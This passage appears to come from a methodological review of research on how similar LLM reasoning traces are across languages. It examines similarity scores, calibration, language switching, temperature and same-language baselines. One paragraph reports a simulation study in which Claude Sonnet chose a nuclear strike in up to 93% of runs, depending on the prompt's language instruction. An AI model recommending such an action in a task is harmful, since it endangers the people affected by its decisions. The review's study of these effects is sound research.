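Sun and colleagues infer from τ being lower than S that the traces differ even more in order than in content. This doesn't follow, because the two scores have different scales and τ can be low when nothing is out of order. Suppose two five-step traces go through the same steps in the same order. Each step has a similarity of 0.55 to its counterpart and 0.35 to the other four, because all the steps are about one problem. S is 0.55, but τ is only 0.32. The formula treats matches as probabilities, and each step here has only a 49% chance of matching its counterpart, which lowers τ. If the similarity to the other steps is 0.25 instead, τ rises to 0.61. Average τ values between 0.307 and 0.470 are therefore compatible with a lot of reordering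 or with very little.

The Hindi and Russian traces about gas pressure have the opposite combination, a τ of 0.832 and an S of only 0.269. Here are their steps side by side.

| Hindi trace | Russian trace |
|---|---|
| (no counterpart) | 1. Lists the data |
| 1. Finds the original volume: 4.65 + 2.20 = 6.85 dm³ | 2. Finds the original volume: 4.65 + 2.20 = 6.85 dm³ |
| 2. States Boyle's law | 3. Applies Boyle's law and computes 3.4212 bar |
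| 3. Computes 3.4213 bar | (part of step 3) |
| 4. Converts to 3.377 atmospheres | 4. Converts to 3.376 atmospheres |
| 5. Rounds to 3.38 atmospheres | 5. Rounds to 3.38 atmospheres |

If the traces differed only in how they divide the work, S would be about 0.79. This estimate assumes that the list of data matches nothing, Hindi steps 2 and 3 each count as two-thirds of a match with Russian step 3, and everything else matches perfectly. The remaining drop of half a point must come from low similarity scores between steps that do the same thing, which supports the earlier suspicion about short steps full of formulas. One pair can't show how often this happens, but some of the measured divergence on SciBench probably doesn't reflect a difference in reasoning.

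### Where the traces part

Not every benchmark shows the rise in the middle and drop at the end described earlier for SciBench. The table gives Sun and colleagues' average best match for steps at each position in the English trace.

| Benchmark | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.526 | 0.487 | 0.483 |
| MMLU-ProX | 0.539 | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.515 | 0.497 |
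| SciBench | 0.546 | 0.583 | 0.600 | 0.588 | 0.494 |

The weak match at the concluding step appears in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, and the other two show almost no gap. The biggest gap, 0.137, is for DeepSeek-V3.2 on SciBench. One reason may be that the parser stops before the line with the final answer, so the last step is whatever the model writes to conclude. In the sandals example, the English trace ends with a list of dangers and the Spanish one with advice on footwear.

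Sun and colleagues also recorded the first English step whose best match scored below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, among pairs of traces with at least one such step, it was the opening step in 57% of pairs on SciBench, 45% on MMLU-ProX and 35% on StrategyQA. The percentages depend heavily on the threshold (on SciBench they rise from 45% at 0.4 to 70% at 0.6), but the order of the benchmarks doesn't change. A pair would diverge this early if, for example, one trace began by listing the data while the other started calculating at once.

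The decline towards the end appears in all six languages that Sun and colleagues compared with English. Spanish traces match the English ones best overall and Hindi traces worst.

### Rankings of language pairs

The languages that Claude Opus 4.6 treats most alike differ between benchmarks. Sun and colleagues rank all 21 language pairs by S, and these are the positions of four of them.

| Language pair | StrategyQA | MMLU-ProX | SciBench |
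|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish–Russian | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| English–Spanish | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Arabic–Chinese | 3 | 12 | 19 |
| Hindi–Vietnamese | 21 | 14 | 12 |

The rank correlation of the language pairs' scores is 0.55 between MMLU-ProX and SciBench, 0.37 between MMLU-ProX and StrategyQA, and 0.11 between StrategyQA and SciBench. Sun and colleagues describe English–Spanish as consistently among the strongest pairs, but it isn't on StrategyQA. The differences on StrategyQA are small, with all 21 pairs scoring between 0.545 and 0.625. Using a different translator to estimate the calibration ceilings raised the Hindi–Vietnamese score by 0.023, more than a quarter of that range.

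Rankings by H are much more stable, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.98 between benchmarks. This stability isn't necessarily an advantage, because H is uncalibrated. English–Spanish ranks first on all three benchmarks, but the encoder alone could produce that result.

### Early reasoning compared with English

Bajpai and Chakraborty compared growing prefixes with English using 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and two models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. They classed English, German, Italian and Portuguese as high-resource languages, meaning models see a lot of text in them during training, and Vietnamese and Tagalog as low-resource.

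Early reasoning in Vietnamese and Tagalog was less similar to English than early reasoning in the other languages. The pattern appeared both with a multilingual encoder and after translation into English. Bajpai and Chakraborty present these results as curves, so it is hard to put a number on the gap. In a separate comparison of 32-token openings, the high-resource languages also resembled one another more, while the low-resource ones were less similar both to them and to each other, especially in the Qwen model. (Repeated samples within a low-resource language varied more too.)

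Bajpai and Chakraborty rule out the encoder and the translation as explanations because both methods agree, and infer a deeper misalignment in how the models reason. This inference is too strong, because both methods compare equal numbers of tokens, which may hold less reasoning in Tagalog than in English. In addition, GPT-4o translated the questions into Vietnamese and Tagalog, while the four high-resource versions already existed, so any faults in its translations affect only the low-resource group.

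Models' internal activations provide some support for the general pattern. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that these activations are also closer to the English ones in high-resource languages.

In a larger study, *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026) tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters in ten languages, on grade-school and AIME problems. They measured similarity to the English trace with the cosine between LaBSE embeddings and with Smith–Waterman alignment, which finds the stretches where two sequences match best. On average, traces more similar to the English ones were more often correct, but the links between trace features and accuracy varied a lot by language, and some reversed. On AIME, where traces averaged 275 steps, the alignment score predicted accuracy better than the cosine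 did in all four models. LaBSE has a token limit, so the cosine would have covered only the openings of these traces unless the researchers split them.

Zhao and colleagues compared traces by swapping them between languages instead of measuring text similarity. They gave a model a question in one language with the trace it had written for the same question in another, and had it answer directly. If the two traces contain the same reasoning, the swap shouldn't change the answer. In one version, they first translated every trace into English to separate its content from its language. They found that traces were often not interchangeable and that their quality varied by language. But accuracy also depended on the question's language even when the trace was the same, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the reasoning in the traces differs.

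### Studies of answers and responses

Some results on multilingual consistency sound widely applicable but involve no reasoning traces. In *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, Campese and Lauriola tested 11 models in English, Italian, German, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese. They took 1,000 factual questions, had other models reword them in each language, and computed the average LaBSE cosine similarity between the answers to different wordings of the same question. They call this average semantic coherence and multiply it by 100.

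Coherence varied by language, though not in the same way for every model. For Qwen3-4B it ranged from 46.7 in Italian to 56.5 in Vietnamese. Campese and Lauriola suggest that Vietnamese scores well because its words change form less. The scores are not calibrated, so the gap could also come from how LaBSE treats Vietnamese text. Neither explanation accounts for DeepSeek-R1-32B, which had its lowest score in Vietnamese (38.6).

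Each model also has an overall score, which presumably includes comparisons between languages. For all 11 models, this score is lower than the average of the six single-language scores, with a mean gap of about five points. This suggests that changing the language alters an answer more than rewording the question does. However, the answers are short, such as a name or a date, and the study doesn't show whether the reasoning behind them would change by a similar amount.

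Nguyen and colleagues also compared full responses to open questions about ethics, culture, health and society, varying the question language and the response language separately. English responses were 37% shorter when the question was in Norwegian than when it was in English. The high mean similarity reported earlier (0.83) covers all four combinations of question and response language, so a whole-response score, like H, can stay high even when the text changes a great deal.

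### Traces in the wrong language

Reasoning models often fall back into English, so a similarity score may compare two English texts. Zhao and colleagues instructed Qwen3-32B to think in the language of the question and measured the share of its sentences that were in that language. The share was 81% for Chinese and 70% for Arabic, but no more than 5% for Bengali, German, Hindi, Spanish, Swahili and seven other languages, where the model mostly reasoned in English. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found that Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models also defaulted to English on AIME problems in 11 languages, with Chinese and Russian as partial exceptions for some Qwen3 models.

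Calibration would make the comparison even less accurate if a model's "Spanish" and "Hindi" traces were both in English, because it would rescale their similarity with a floor and ceiling meant for Spanish and Hindi.

The switch can also depend on the question's difficulty. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) tested eight models in eight languages on PolyMath, which has four levels ranging from school mathematics to olympiad problems. They told each model to reason in the language of the question. The table compares results on the two lowest levels for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the same Qwen model that Bajpai and Chakraborty used.

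| Language | Traces in the requested language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% → 1.6% | 47.5% → 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% → 1.9% | 4.5% → 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% → 11.7% | 22.9% → 41.9% |

The model got more problems right as they got harder, probably because it had stopped reasoning in the language of the question. Similarity to English also rose sharply at the second difficulty level, which readers could mistake for evidence that the model reasons more consistently on harder problems.

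Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking did not reason in Arabic at any level, so its share of compliant traces could not fall. In Russian, the DeepSeek model's share fell only from 97.1% at the lowest level to 86.7% at the highest.

When a model switches languages while reasoning, it doesn't always switch to English. Sapenov and Savelka (2026), in *mmPISA-bench*, gave Claude and GPT models questions from the international PISA school tests in 43 languages. When the question was in Kazakh, Claude did some of its reasoning in Russian, and sometimes changed language within one response. They noticed the switch because one of them reads both languages. Software that checks only the script would miss it, since both texts are in Cyrillic.

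Training explains at least some of the switching. In an experiment in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) that didn't constrain the response language during training, the share of English responses rose from 47% in the first pass through the data to 83% in the second. Some developers train against switching. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) notes that Mistral, for example, rewarded its Magistral model for keeping to one language. Researchers therefore have to check whether each model they compare switches languages.

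This problem probably affects Sun and colleagues' results less than results for long reasoning traces, because they turned the models' reasoning mode off and asked for the steps in the response itself. Shafique and Marchisio tested three models without a reasoning mode and found that, even on the hardest problems, the models responded in the requested language at least 90% of the time in 23 of 24 cases. Still, Sun and colleagues point out that an automatic check of the script can't tell a Spanish trace from an English one. They asked their human raters to flag traces in the wrong language, but don't report how many were flagged.

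Both models in Bajpai and Chakraborty's study sometimes switched to English partway through a reasoning trace. The Llama model did so far more often, and switching was more common in low-resource languages. Any switch within the first 1,000 tokens would make the Vietnamese and Tagalog traces look more like the English ones, so the real gap may be larger than the one they measured.

### Which traces the scores describe

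Sun and colleagues' filter removed 39% of the 189,000 possible trace pairs. It kept 86% of the pairs for Claude Opus 4.6 on StrategyQA but only 37% for Qwen3-32B on SciBench. If the judge rejects the reasoning behind a correct answer in any one language, the filter drops the question in all seven.

The filter makes sense because two traces with different answers are bound to differ somewhere. But it limits the averages to questions that a model handles well in at least two languages, and users' questions may not meet that condition, so the filter probably makes traces look more alike than they would in ordinary use. For Claude Opus 4.6 on MMLU-ProX, S averages 0.525 on 65 rejected questions and 0.569 on the questions that passed.

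Bajpai and Chakraborty applied no such filter, and most of their traces from the Qwen model lead to wrong answers. Its accuracy was 12% to 18% in English and 4% to 11% in Tagalog, depending on how long it could reason. Their low similarity for Tagalog and Sun and colleagues' S of about 0.55 therefore come from very different sets of traces, and they also measure similarity with different scores.

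Filtering for correct answers can also increase the share of traces that switch languages. In the Swahili results above, nearly nine in ten of the correct answers at the two levels come from the second level, where the model hardly ever reasoned in Swahili. If a study kept only correct answers, most of its "Swahili" traces would be in another language.

The prompt also affects the traces. Sun and colleagues' instructions are in English whatever the language of the question, and they prescribe a method. For StrategyQA, the model has to identify the implicit sub-questions, establish the facts for each in a separate step, and then combine them. For SciBench, it has to show every important calculation. Following the same method in every language probably makes the traces more alike than free-form reasoning would. The benchmarks are also hard to compare because their instructions differ, and SciBench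 may have the highest average S because of its instructions rather than its subject.

The prompt for every language except English includes an extra sentence telling the model which language to write in. Such an instruction can change a model's decisions as well as its language. In a simulated nuclear crisis described in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt. Adding an instruction to think and write in English raised the rate to 93%, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese to the same English prompt gave a rate of 37%. A question about sandals is very different from that scenario, so the instruction may not have a similar effect there.

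One remedy is to keep only traces in the requested language, and Ki and colleagues used a language detector to ensure that theirs were. But this adds another filter, which removes the most traces where models switch languages most often. At PolyMath's second level, which has 125 problems, only 1.6% of the traces requested in Bengali were in Bengali, or about two per run.

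## How much of the difference is due to language

To find how much of the difference between English and Hindi traces is due to language, we need a same-language baseline, which is the similarity between two traces in one language. Two English traces for the same question also differ, because the software picks tokens at random or because the question was worded differently. Suppose the average S between English and Hindi traces is 0.55. If two English traces also score 0.55, changing to Hindi has added no difference, but if they score 0.95, nearly all of the difference came with the change of language.

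A baseline from repeated English runs is hard to get with greedy decoding, because the same prompt produces the same trace each time. The baseline similarity is then 1, and every difference across languages looks like an effect of language.

### Two English versions of each question

To get around this, Sun and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to paraphrase each English question, keeping every number, name and unit but reusing as little of the original wording as possible. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2 then answered both versions with greedy decoding. For each question, the researchers compared S between the two English traces with the average S between the original English trace and its counterparts in up to six other languages. They started with about 100 questions per benchmark, and 337 passed the usual filter, counting each model separately.

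| Benchmark and model | Questions | S, two English traces | S, English and another language | Average difference | Difference after correcting for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-ProX, GPT-OSS-120B | 59 | 0.658 | 0.534 | 0.120 | 0.116 |
| MMLU-ProX, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68 | 0.609 | 0.543 | 0.071 | 0.057 |
| SciBench, GPT-OSS-120B | 41 | 0.695 | 0.562 | 0.136 | 0.124 |
| SciBench, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47 | 0.591 | 0.509 | 0.083 | 0.059 |
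| StrategyQA, GPT-OSS-120B | 57 | 0.615 | 0.575 | 0.041 | 0.046 |
| StrategyQA, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65 | 0.608 | 0.507 | 0.101 | 0.100 |

(The differences are averages over questions, so they don't exactly equal the gaps between the two S columns.)

The two English traces were more alike in all six rows and on 272 of the 337 questions. The average difference was 0.090 (95% confidence interval 0.077 to 0.103), which suggests a language effect.

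The difference due to language is small compared with the difference already present between English pairs. Across the six rows, S averages 0.629 within English and 0.538 across languages. The English pairs fall 0.371 short of the maximum of 1, and changing the language adds another 0.091. About 80% of the total shortfall therefore appears without any change of language. A maximum of 1 is unrealistic, since even the direct translation in the Aristotle example scored 0.827. If we use 0.827 as the maximum instead, the share is about 69%. These are our own rough figures, and they treat S as an evenly spaced scale, which it may not be.

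Sun and colleagues conclude that the reasons a reader gets can depend more on the language of the question than on its wording. This is true of the total differences, but translating a question also changes the prompt, and any change to a prompt can make greedy decoding produce different text. By the figures above, the extra difference from language is between a quarter and a half of the difference that rewording alone produces.

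The order score τ shows a similar pattern, averaging 0.439 between the two English traces and 0.378 across languages. A τ of about 0.4 is normal for these two models within English, so the low values in the main experiment are weak evidence that changing the language reorders the reasoning.

The mismatch between H and S also appears within English. Of the English pairs in the top quarter on H, between 41.2% and 60.0% were outside the top quarter on S, compared with 50.5% to 64.6% across languages in the same run. Each within-English figure is based on the top quarter of only 41 to 68 trace pairs, so a single pair can move it by several points.

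#### Whether calibration produced the gap

This control compares average levels of S between language pairs, so a difference in calibration alone could create a gap. To check, Sun and colleagues rescaled a raw cosine of 0.60 with each pair's floor and ceiling. The result was up to 0.024 higher with the English–English constants. Subtracting each row's excess leaves differences of 0.046 to 0.124. They had set minimum differences in advance for MMLU-ProX (0.030) and SciBench (0.015), and all four rows exceed them.

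The check uses only one cosine, but a difference in floors matters more at low cosines and a difference in ceilings matters more at high ones. Floors and ceilings also can't fully correct for shared phrasing. Two English traces from one model can reuse phrases word for word, which an English and a Hindi trace can't. The English ceiling comes from sentences that a model reworded, so reused phrases could score above it. Lee and colleagues found that small changes in wording or notation accounted for most of the effect on their similarity scores, and that also changing the solution's layout added little. Some of the 0.090 may therefore come from shared phrasing. But the paraphrases were unusually free, which probably made the two English traces less alike than ordinary rewording would.

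#### What the control leaves out

The most important gap is that Sun and colleagues did not resample an identical prompt at a temperature above 0, as they acknowledge. Their baseline shows how a greedy trace changes when the question is reworded, but not how much the model's traces vary when the prompt stays the same. They also used only one paraphrase per question and tested only two of the six models this way, excluding Claude Opus 4.6, the source of most of their detailed results.

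The baseline is also only in English. If Hindi traces vary more among themselves than English traces do, the similarity between English and Hindi will be lower than the similarity within English, even when the model's typical trace makes the same points in both languages. We need a baseline in each language to rule this out.

### Sampling the same prompt again

Bajpai and Chakraborty provide such baselines for the openings of traces. For each question, they sampled 100 openings of 32 tokens in each of six languages, translated them into English, and compared those from the same language with each other.

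Openings in Vietnamese and Tagalog were generally less alike than those in English, German, Italian and Portuguese, especially for the Qwen model. Translation alone doesn't explain this, because the German, Italian and Portuguese openings went through the same translator. But a 32-token opening may end partway through the first sentence of a Tagalog trace, and translating an unfinished sentence involves guesswork, which adds variation. Every prompt also contained the same worked example and a phrase such as "Let us think step-by-step in English", so the openings may partly show how closely the model copies a familiar formula. We can't infer from the openings that whole traces vary more in Tagalog, although that seems likely.

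Results on finished answers support the same conclusion. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) asked four reasoning models 100 open-ended questions in English. They started the thinking text with a phrase in one of 15 languages to make the models think in that language, but had them answer in English. They sampled 15 answers per question and language at a temperature of 0.6, then averaged the cosine similarities over all pairs of answers.

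| Model | English thinking | Average of 14 other languages | Lowest of the 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.808 (Occitan) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.878 | 0.868 | 0.850 (Hebrew) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.821 | 0.800 | 0.777 (Occitan) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.812 | 0.799 | 0.762 (Hebrew) |

In the three Qwen3 models, answers were most alike when the model thought in English. In the DeepSeek model, answers were more alike when it thought in Malay, Chinese, French or Bulgarian than when it thought in English. The differences are small, but they suggest that an English baseline is often too high for other languages, which would make the language effect look bigger than it is.

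There is less evidence about the order of points. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, told models to argue about moral dilemmas and put the most important arguments first. They sampled ten responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.9, inferred a ranking of values from the order of the arguments in each set of responses, and correlated the rankings. The rankings agreed more after the models were trained on human preferences or instructions, and more on everyday dilemmas than on survey questions about public issues. Each ranking pools many dilemmas, so the order within a single response could vary much more.

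### What temperature does to traces

The software divides the model's raw score l for each token by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{l_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}$$

If two tokens have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 at a temperature of 1, the more likely token has a probability of 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.60 at a temperature of 2. Sampling a different token early in a trace can change the reasoning that follows.

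Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 answer 100 multiple-choice problems ten times each at temperatures from 0 to 1.6. They compared the chain-of-thought responses using six measures of text similarity, from counts of shared words to sentence embeddings. The responses became less similar as the temperature rose, especially above 1.0. Accuracy hardly changed up to 1.0, then fell to zero at around 1.6, where the text was incoherent. Similarity also fell with temperature in the eight other models they tested between 0 and 1.0. The models date from 2022 to 2024 and the problems were in English, but the pattern should be general, since raising the temperature flattens the model's token probabilities and so produces more varied text. A model's chain-of-thought responses can therefore become less similar while its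 accuracy stays about the same.

More recent results fit this. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares greedy decoding with three samples per problem at a temperature of 0.6. Llama 3.1 8B wrote traces 15–20% longer when sampling. Best-match scores tend to rise with the number of steps, so a change of temperature could affect S through length alone. In the same paper, all three samples from a small DeepSeek model gave the same answer on 93% of the problems in one dataset. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, found no significant difference in any of 11 models' choices between temperature 0 and the setting the vendor recommends, though the traces could still differ.

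#### Why temperature 0 is not a neutral setting

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, show that a model's greedy answer can be unrepresentative of its sampled answers. They repeatedly asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when an organisation called Kreeda Bharti was established (the correct answer is 1992). At the default temperature the answers averaged 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years, but at temperature 0 the model answered 1986 every time. If the greedy answer were 1986 in Hebrew and 1992 in Hindi, we might conclude that the model knows different things in the two languages, even though its sampled answers could centre on the same year in both.

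Piratla and colleagues argue that most differences between languages in factual answers come from random variation between sampled answers. They sampled ten answers per question and language from five models and averaged the answers' embeddings. As they averaged more answers, the average for the original language moved closer to those for the other languages. With ten answers, the distance was within the range expected for equivalent answers on about 90% of the questions in one dataset. In a second dataset, which mixed languages within multiple-choice questions, they estimated that about 95% of the questions showed no systematic difference.

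Averaging reduces the random part of a distance whether or not a systematic difference remains, so the reduction alone is weak evidence about how much of the difference is due to language. The distance that remains after averaging is better evidence. But for the first dataset, the study averaged the answers from all 11 other languages together, so if Korean answers were off in one direction and Hebrew answers in the opposite direction, the errors could cancel. The study also covers short answers, which can vary much less than reasoning traces.

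#### Changing language and temperature together

Xu and Zhang had Qwen3-8B think in English, Chinese, Bulgarian, Hebrew, or a different language for each sample, and sampled 15 answers per question at six temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. Answers became more varied as the temperature rose, and changing the thinking language added further variety. Mixing the languages at a temperature of 1.0 gave about as much variety as English alone at 2.0.

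The paper's main results, at a temperature of 0.6, can be used to estimate how much of this variety requires a mixture of languages. A model sorted the 15 answers into groups that do the same job. For Qwen3-8B on the first question set, the average was 4.3 groups with English thinking, 5.4 with one other language and 6.6 with 15 different languages. About half of the 2.3-group increase from English to the mixture therefore appears with a single language other than English. Across the four models, this share is between 44% and 56% on the first question set, but it ranges from 12% to 65% on a second set, so there is no stable figure. Still, much of what looks like a difference between languages can be extra variation within one of them.

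These open-ended questions have many acceptable answers, and Xu and Zhang compared only the final English answers. The thinking text might vary more or less than the answers do.

### Separating variation from a change of direction

For scores that are cosines between single vectors, we can separate the variation within each language from the difference between languages. We derived this ourselves, and the numbers are invented.

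Take one question. Let x be the embedding of a random English trace and y that of a random Swahili trace, both scaled to length 1. If we sample the traces independently, the average similarity between languages depends only on the two mean vectors:

$$\mathbb{E}[x\cdot y]=\mu_x\cdot\mu_y$$

For the same reason, the average similarity between two independent English traces x and x′ is the squared length of the English mean:

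$$\mathbb{E}[x\cdot x']=\|\mu_x\|^2$$

The mean vector has length 1 only if all the traces have the same embedding. The more they vary, the shorter it gets. We can now divide out the two lengths, which leaves the cosine between the means:

$$R=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x\cdot y]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[x\cdot x']\;\mathbb{E}[y\cdot y']}}=\cos(\mu_x,\mu_y)$$

Suppose the average similarity is 0.81 within English, 0.49 within Swahili and 0.567 across the two. The means then have lengths of 0.9 and 0.7, so R is 0.567/(0.9 × 0.7) = 0.90.

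If the English and Swahili means pointed in exactly the same direction, the similarity would still drop from 0.81 to 0.63. The greater variation within Swahili therefore accounts for 0.18 of the 0.243 drop to 0.567, or about three-quarters, and a difference in direction accounts for only 0.063. Without a Swahili baseline, we would attribute the drop to the change of language. In this example, a Swahili trace is even more similar to a random English trace (0.567) than to another random Swahili one (0.49).

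Bajpai and Chakraborty's similarities for 32-token openings are cosines of this kind. Vietnamese and Tagalog openings are therefore less similar to those in other languages partly because they vary more within each language. This means the low similarity isn't fully separate evidence that the model starts reasoning differently in Tagalog.

#### Computing it from a limited sample

The same-language average must leave out comparisons of a trace with itself. The diversity score in *Implicit Actor Critic Coupling via a Supervised Learning Framework for RLVR* (2025) has the right form, since it averages only over distinct pairs of outputs for one question. With n traces, that average is

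$$W=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}x_i\cdot x_j$$

With few samples, the cosine between two languages' average embeddings is too low, because the squared length of a sample average includes each trace's similarity of 1 with itself. In our example, ten traces per language would give about 0.85 instead of 0.90, and 100 traces would give 0.89. *GYROval* uses the same method to compare models and reports cosines of 0.576 to 0.733 between their mean trace vectors.

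#### What the ratio can miss

An R of 1 shows only that the two averages point the same way. For example, if every English trace combines two arguments and each Swahili trace uses just one of them, chosen at random, the averages could point the same way even though no Swahili trace closely resembles an English one.

The encoder can also affect R. Piratla and colleagues found that the main differences among their answer embeddings often reflected the script, and they had to look at less prominent dimensions to see differences in meaning. An encoder like that would lower R even for perfect translations. But most encoders also give unrelated texts a cosine above 0, which raises R. If traces about different questions had an average similarity of 0.30 across languages, the same formula would give them an R of 0.48, so we should compare an R of 0.90 with 0.48 rather than 0. Translating the traces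 into one language before encoding them would reduce the effect of script but introduce some translation errors.

#### Why it does not work for best-match scores

The correction doesn't apply to S or to Ju and colleagues' step distance. It assumes that the average of a product equals the product of the averages, which no longer holds when a score uses only the best match for each step.

Suppose every English trace has the same ten distinct steps, and each Swahili trace contains either the first five or the last five, with equal probability. S is 1 within English, 0.5 on average within Swahili and 0.67 across the two, so the formula gives 0.67/√0.5 = 0.94. If we instead represent each trace by a single vector with one dimension per step, the ratio is exactly 1, because the average Swahili vector gives all ten steps equal weight, as the English vector does. The 0.06 shortfall in the first ratio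 therefore comes from the scoring rule.

Calibration causes a further problem because it subtracts a floor and cuts off values below 0. Suppose each trace has one sentence, the floor is 0.3 and the ceiling is 0.9. English traces are always the same, while Swahili traces alternate at random between two versions that have a raw cosine of 0.3 with each other and 0.8 with the English one. The ratio is 0.99 with raw cosines but 1.18 with calibrated scores, and a cosine cannot exceed 1. For S, reporting the averages within each language and across languages side by side is better than dividing them.

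### A design that could answer the question

A study that measures the effect of language needs several traces for every combination of question, language and temperature. Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, took only one response for each combination of settings. They tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level problems with two prompts, with reasoning on or off, at four temperatures. With reasoning on, the plain prompt solved 23 problems and the step-by-step prompt solved 20 at a temperature of 0.7, while at 1.0 the plain prompt solved 20 and the step-by-step prompt solved 23. They conclude that the best prompt depends on the temperature, but a gap of three problems could easily disappear if they ran the same settings again.

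If a model's Hindi trace differs from its English one on a particular question, the model may really treat that question differently in Hindi, or the traces may differ only because of random sampling. One trace per language isn't enough to tell which, even if the comparison covers 500 questions.

We also propose a design of moderate size. It uses 100 questions in five languages, with two wordings in each language. For each prompt, the model generates ten traces at a temperature of 0.6, ten at 1.0, and one with greedy decoding, which makes 210 traces per question and 21,000 per model. This is a large number, but *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) used far more per question. It sampled 1,024 traces at each of 12 temperatures above 0, or more than 12,000 traces per question.

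At each temperature above 0, the 100 traces for a question form 4,950 pairs of three kinds:

| Pair of traces | Pairs per question | What can make them differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same language, same wording | 450 | Random sampling |
| Same language, different wording | 500 | Sampling and wording |
| Different languages | 4,000 | Sampling, wording and language |

The drop from the top row to the middle row shows the effect of wording, and the drop from the middle row to the bottom row shows the added effect of language. Both same-language rows need separate figures for each language. Otherwise, a language with more varied traces could lower the overall figures without anyone noticing. For single-vector cosines, researchers can also compute R for each language pair.

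Researchers should report these figures for every question, or at least show how they are distributed, because an average R of 0.90 could come from 1.0 on 80 questions and 0.5 on the other 20. That would suggest the model treats particular questions differently in another language. Sun and colleagues note that S varies far more between questions than between language pairs, which is why they made their comparison within each question. Confidence intervals should come from resampling questions and traces, because 4,950 pairs built from 100 traces are not 4,950 independent observations.

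Comparing the languages at two temperatures above 0 also helps check the correction. Raising the temperature should lower the similarity within every language. If R stays about the same, the correction is probably separating sampling variation from the difference between languages. If R changes, the temperature has altered the typical trace as well as the spread. The same temperature may produce different amounts of variation in different languages, so each language's baseline has to be measured at the temperature used for the comparison.

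If the researchers kept only correct traces, some questions might have ten English traces and two Swahili ones, and the share removed would probably change with the temperature. It would be safer to compute every score both on all traces and on only the correct ones, and to report how many traces each language lost. Traces in the wrong language would also distort the baselines, since a "Swahili" trace partly in English would lower the similarity within Swahili and raise the similarity to English.

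## What similarity says about correctness and internal computation

Even when a study has every baseline it needs, close agreement between the text of a model's traces in different languages is not enough to conclude either that the answers are probably right or that the model solves the problem the same way internally in each language.

### Traces that agree on a mistake

StrategyQA lists "yes" as the answer to "Is the Foreign and Commonwealth Office a European political agency?" Claude Opus 4.6 answered no in all seven languages that Sun and colleagues tested, with an average S of 0.756, well above its average of 0.598 on StrategyQA questions that passed their filter. In each trace, the model identifies the office as a UK government department, takes "European political agency" to mean an EU or pan-European body, and concludes that a national ministry doesn't qualify. DeepSeek-V3.2 also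 answered no in all seven languages, with an S of 0.700.

The dataset's answer is debatable, and some readers will agree with the models. Either way, the high score shows only that the model interprets the question similarly in each language. That interpretation may still differ from what the question's author meant.

Low similarity sometimes does point to a problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 also answered a question about whether a lifeboat can rescue people in the Hooke Sea, which doesn't exist. In English, Arabic and Vietnamese, it treated the Hooke Sea as an ordinary sea and answered yes. In the other four languages, it identified the sea as fictional and answered no, which is the dataset's answer. S averaged 0.449 and was only 0.268 between English and Hindi. But the answers disagree here, so comparing them is enough to detect the problem without a similarity score.

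A score would be more useful if it could flag pairs with the same wrong answer. Sun and colleagues looked for such pairs among the English–Chinese and English–Spanish traces of all six models. The answers matched in 11,401 pairs, of which 225 were wrong. The wrong pairs had a median S of 0.511, compared with 0.570 for the correct ones. H was almost the same for both groups (0.834 and 0.837).

To measure the contrast, they used a statistic called Cliff's delta. If we draw one correct pair and one wrong pair at random, it is

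$$\delta=P(S_{\text{correct}}>S_{\text{wrong}})-P(S_{\text{correct}}<S_{\text{wrong}})$$

A δ of 0 means neither group tends to score higher. Here δ was 0.293, so the correct pair had the higher S about 65% of the time.

#### How much of this is difficulty

Hard questions could produce both more varied reasoning and more errors, which would link low S to errors even if S had nothing to do with correctness. Sun and colleagues measured difficulty by counting in how many of the seven languages the model answered each question correctly. Among correct pairs, average S rises from 0.526 on questions answered correctly in only two languages to 0.579 on questions answered correctly in all seven. About 85% of correct pairs come from questions answered correctly in all seven languages, while every wrong pair comes from a question answered correctly in at most five.

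Comparing wrong pairs only with correct pairs from questions of the same difficulty reduced δ from 0.293 to 0.073, with a 95% interval from −0.061 to 0.209. Matching on the benchmark as well reduced it to 0.016. Most of the original difference between wrong and correct pairs therefore seems to come from question difficulty.

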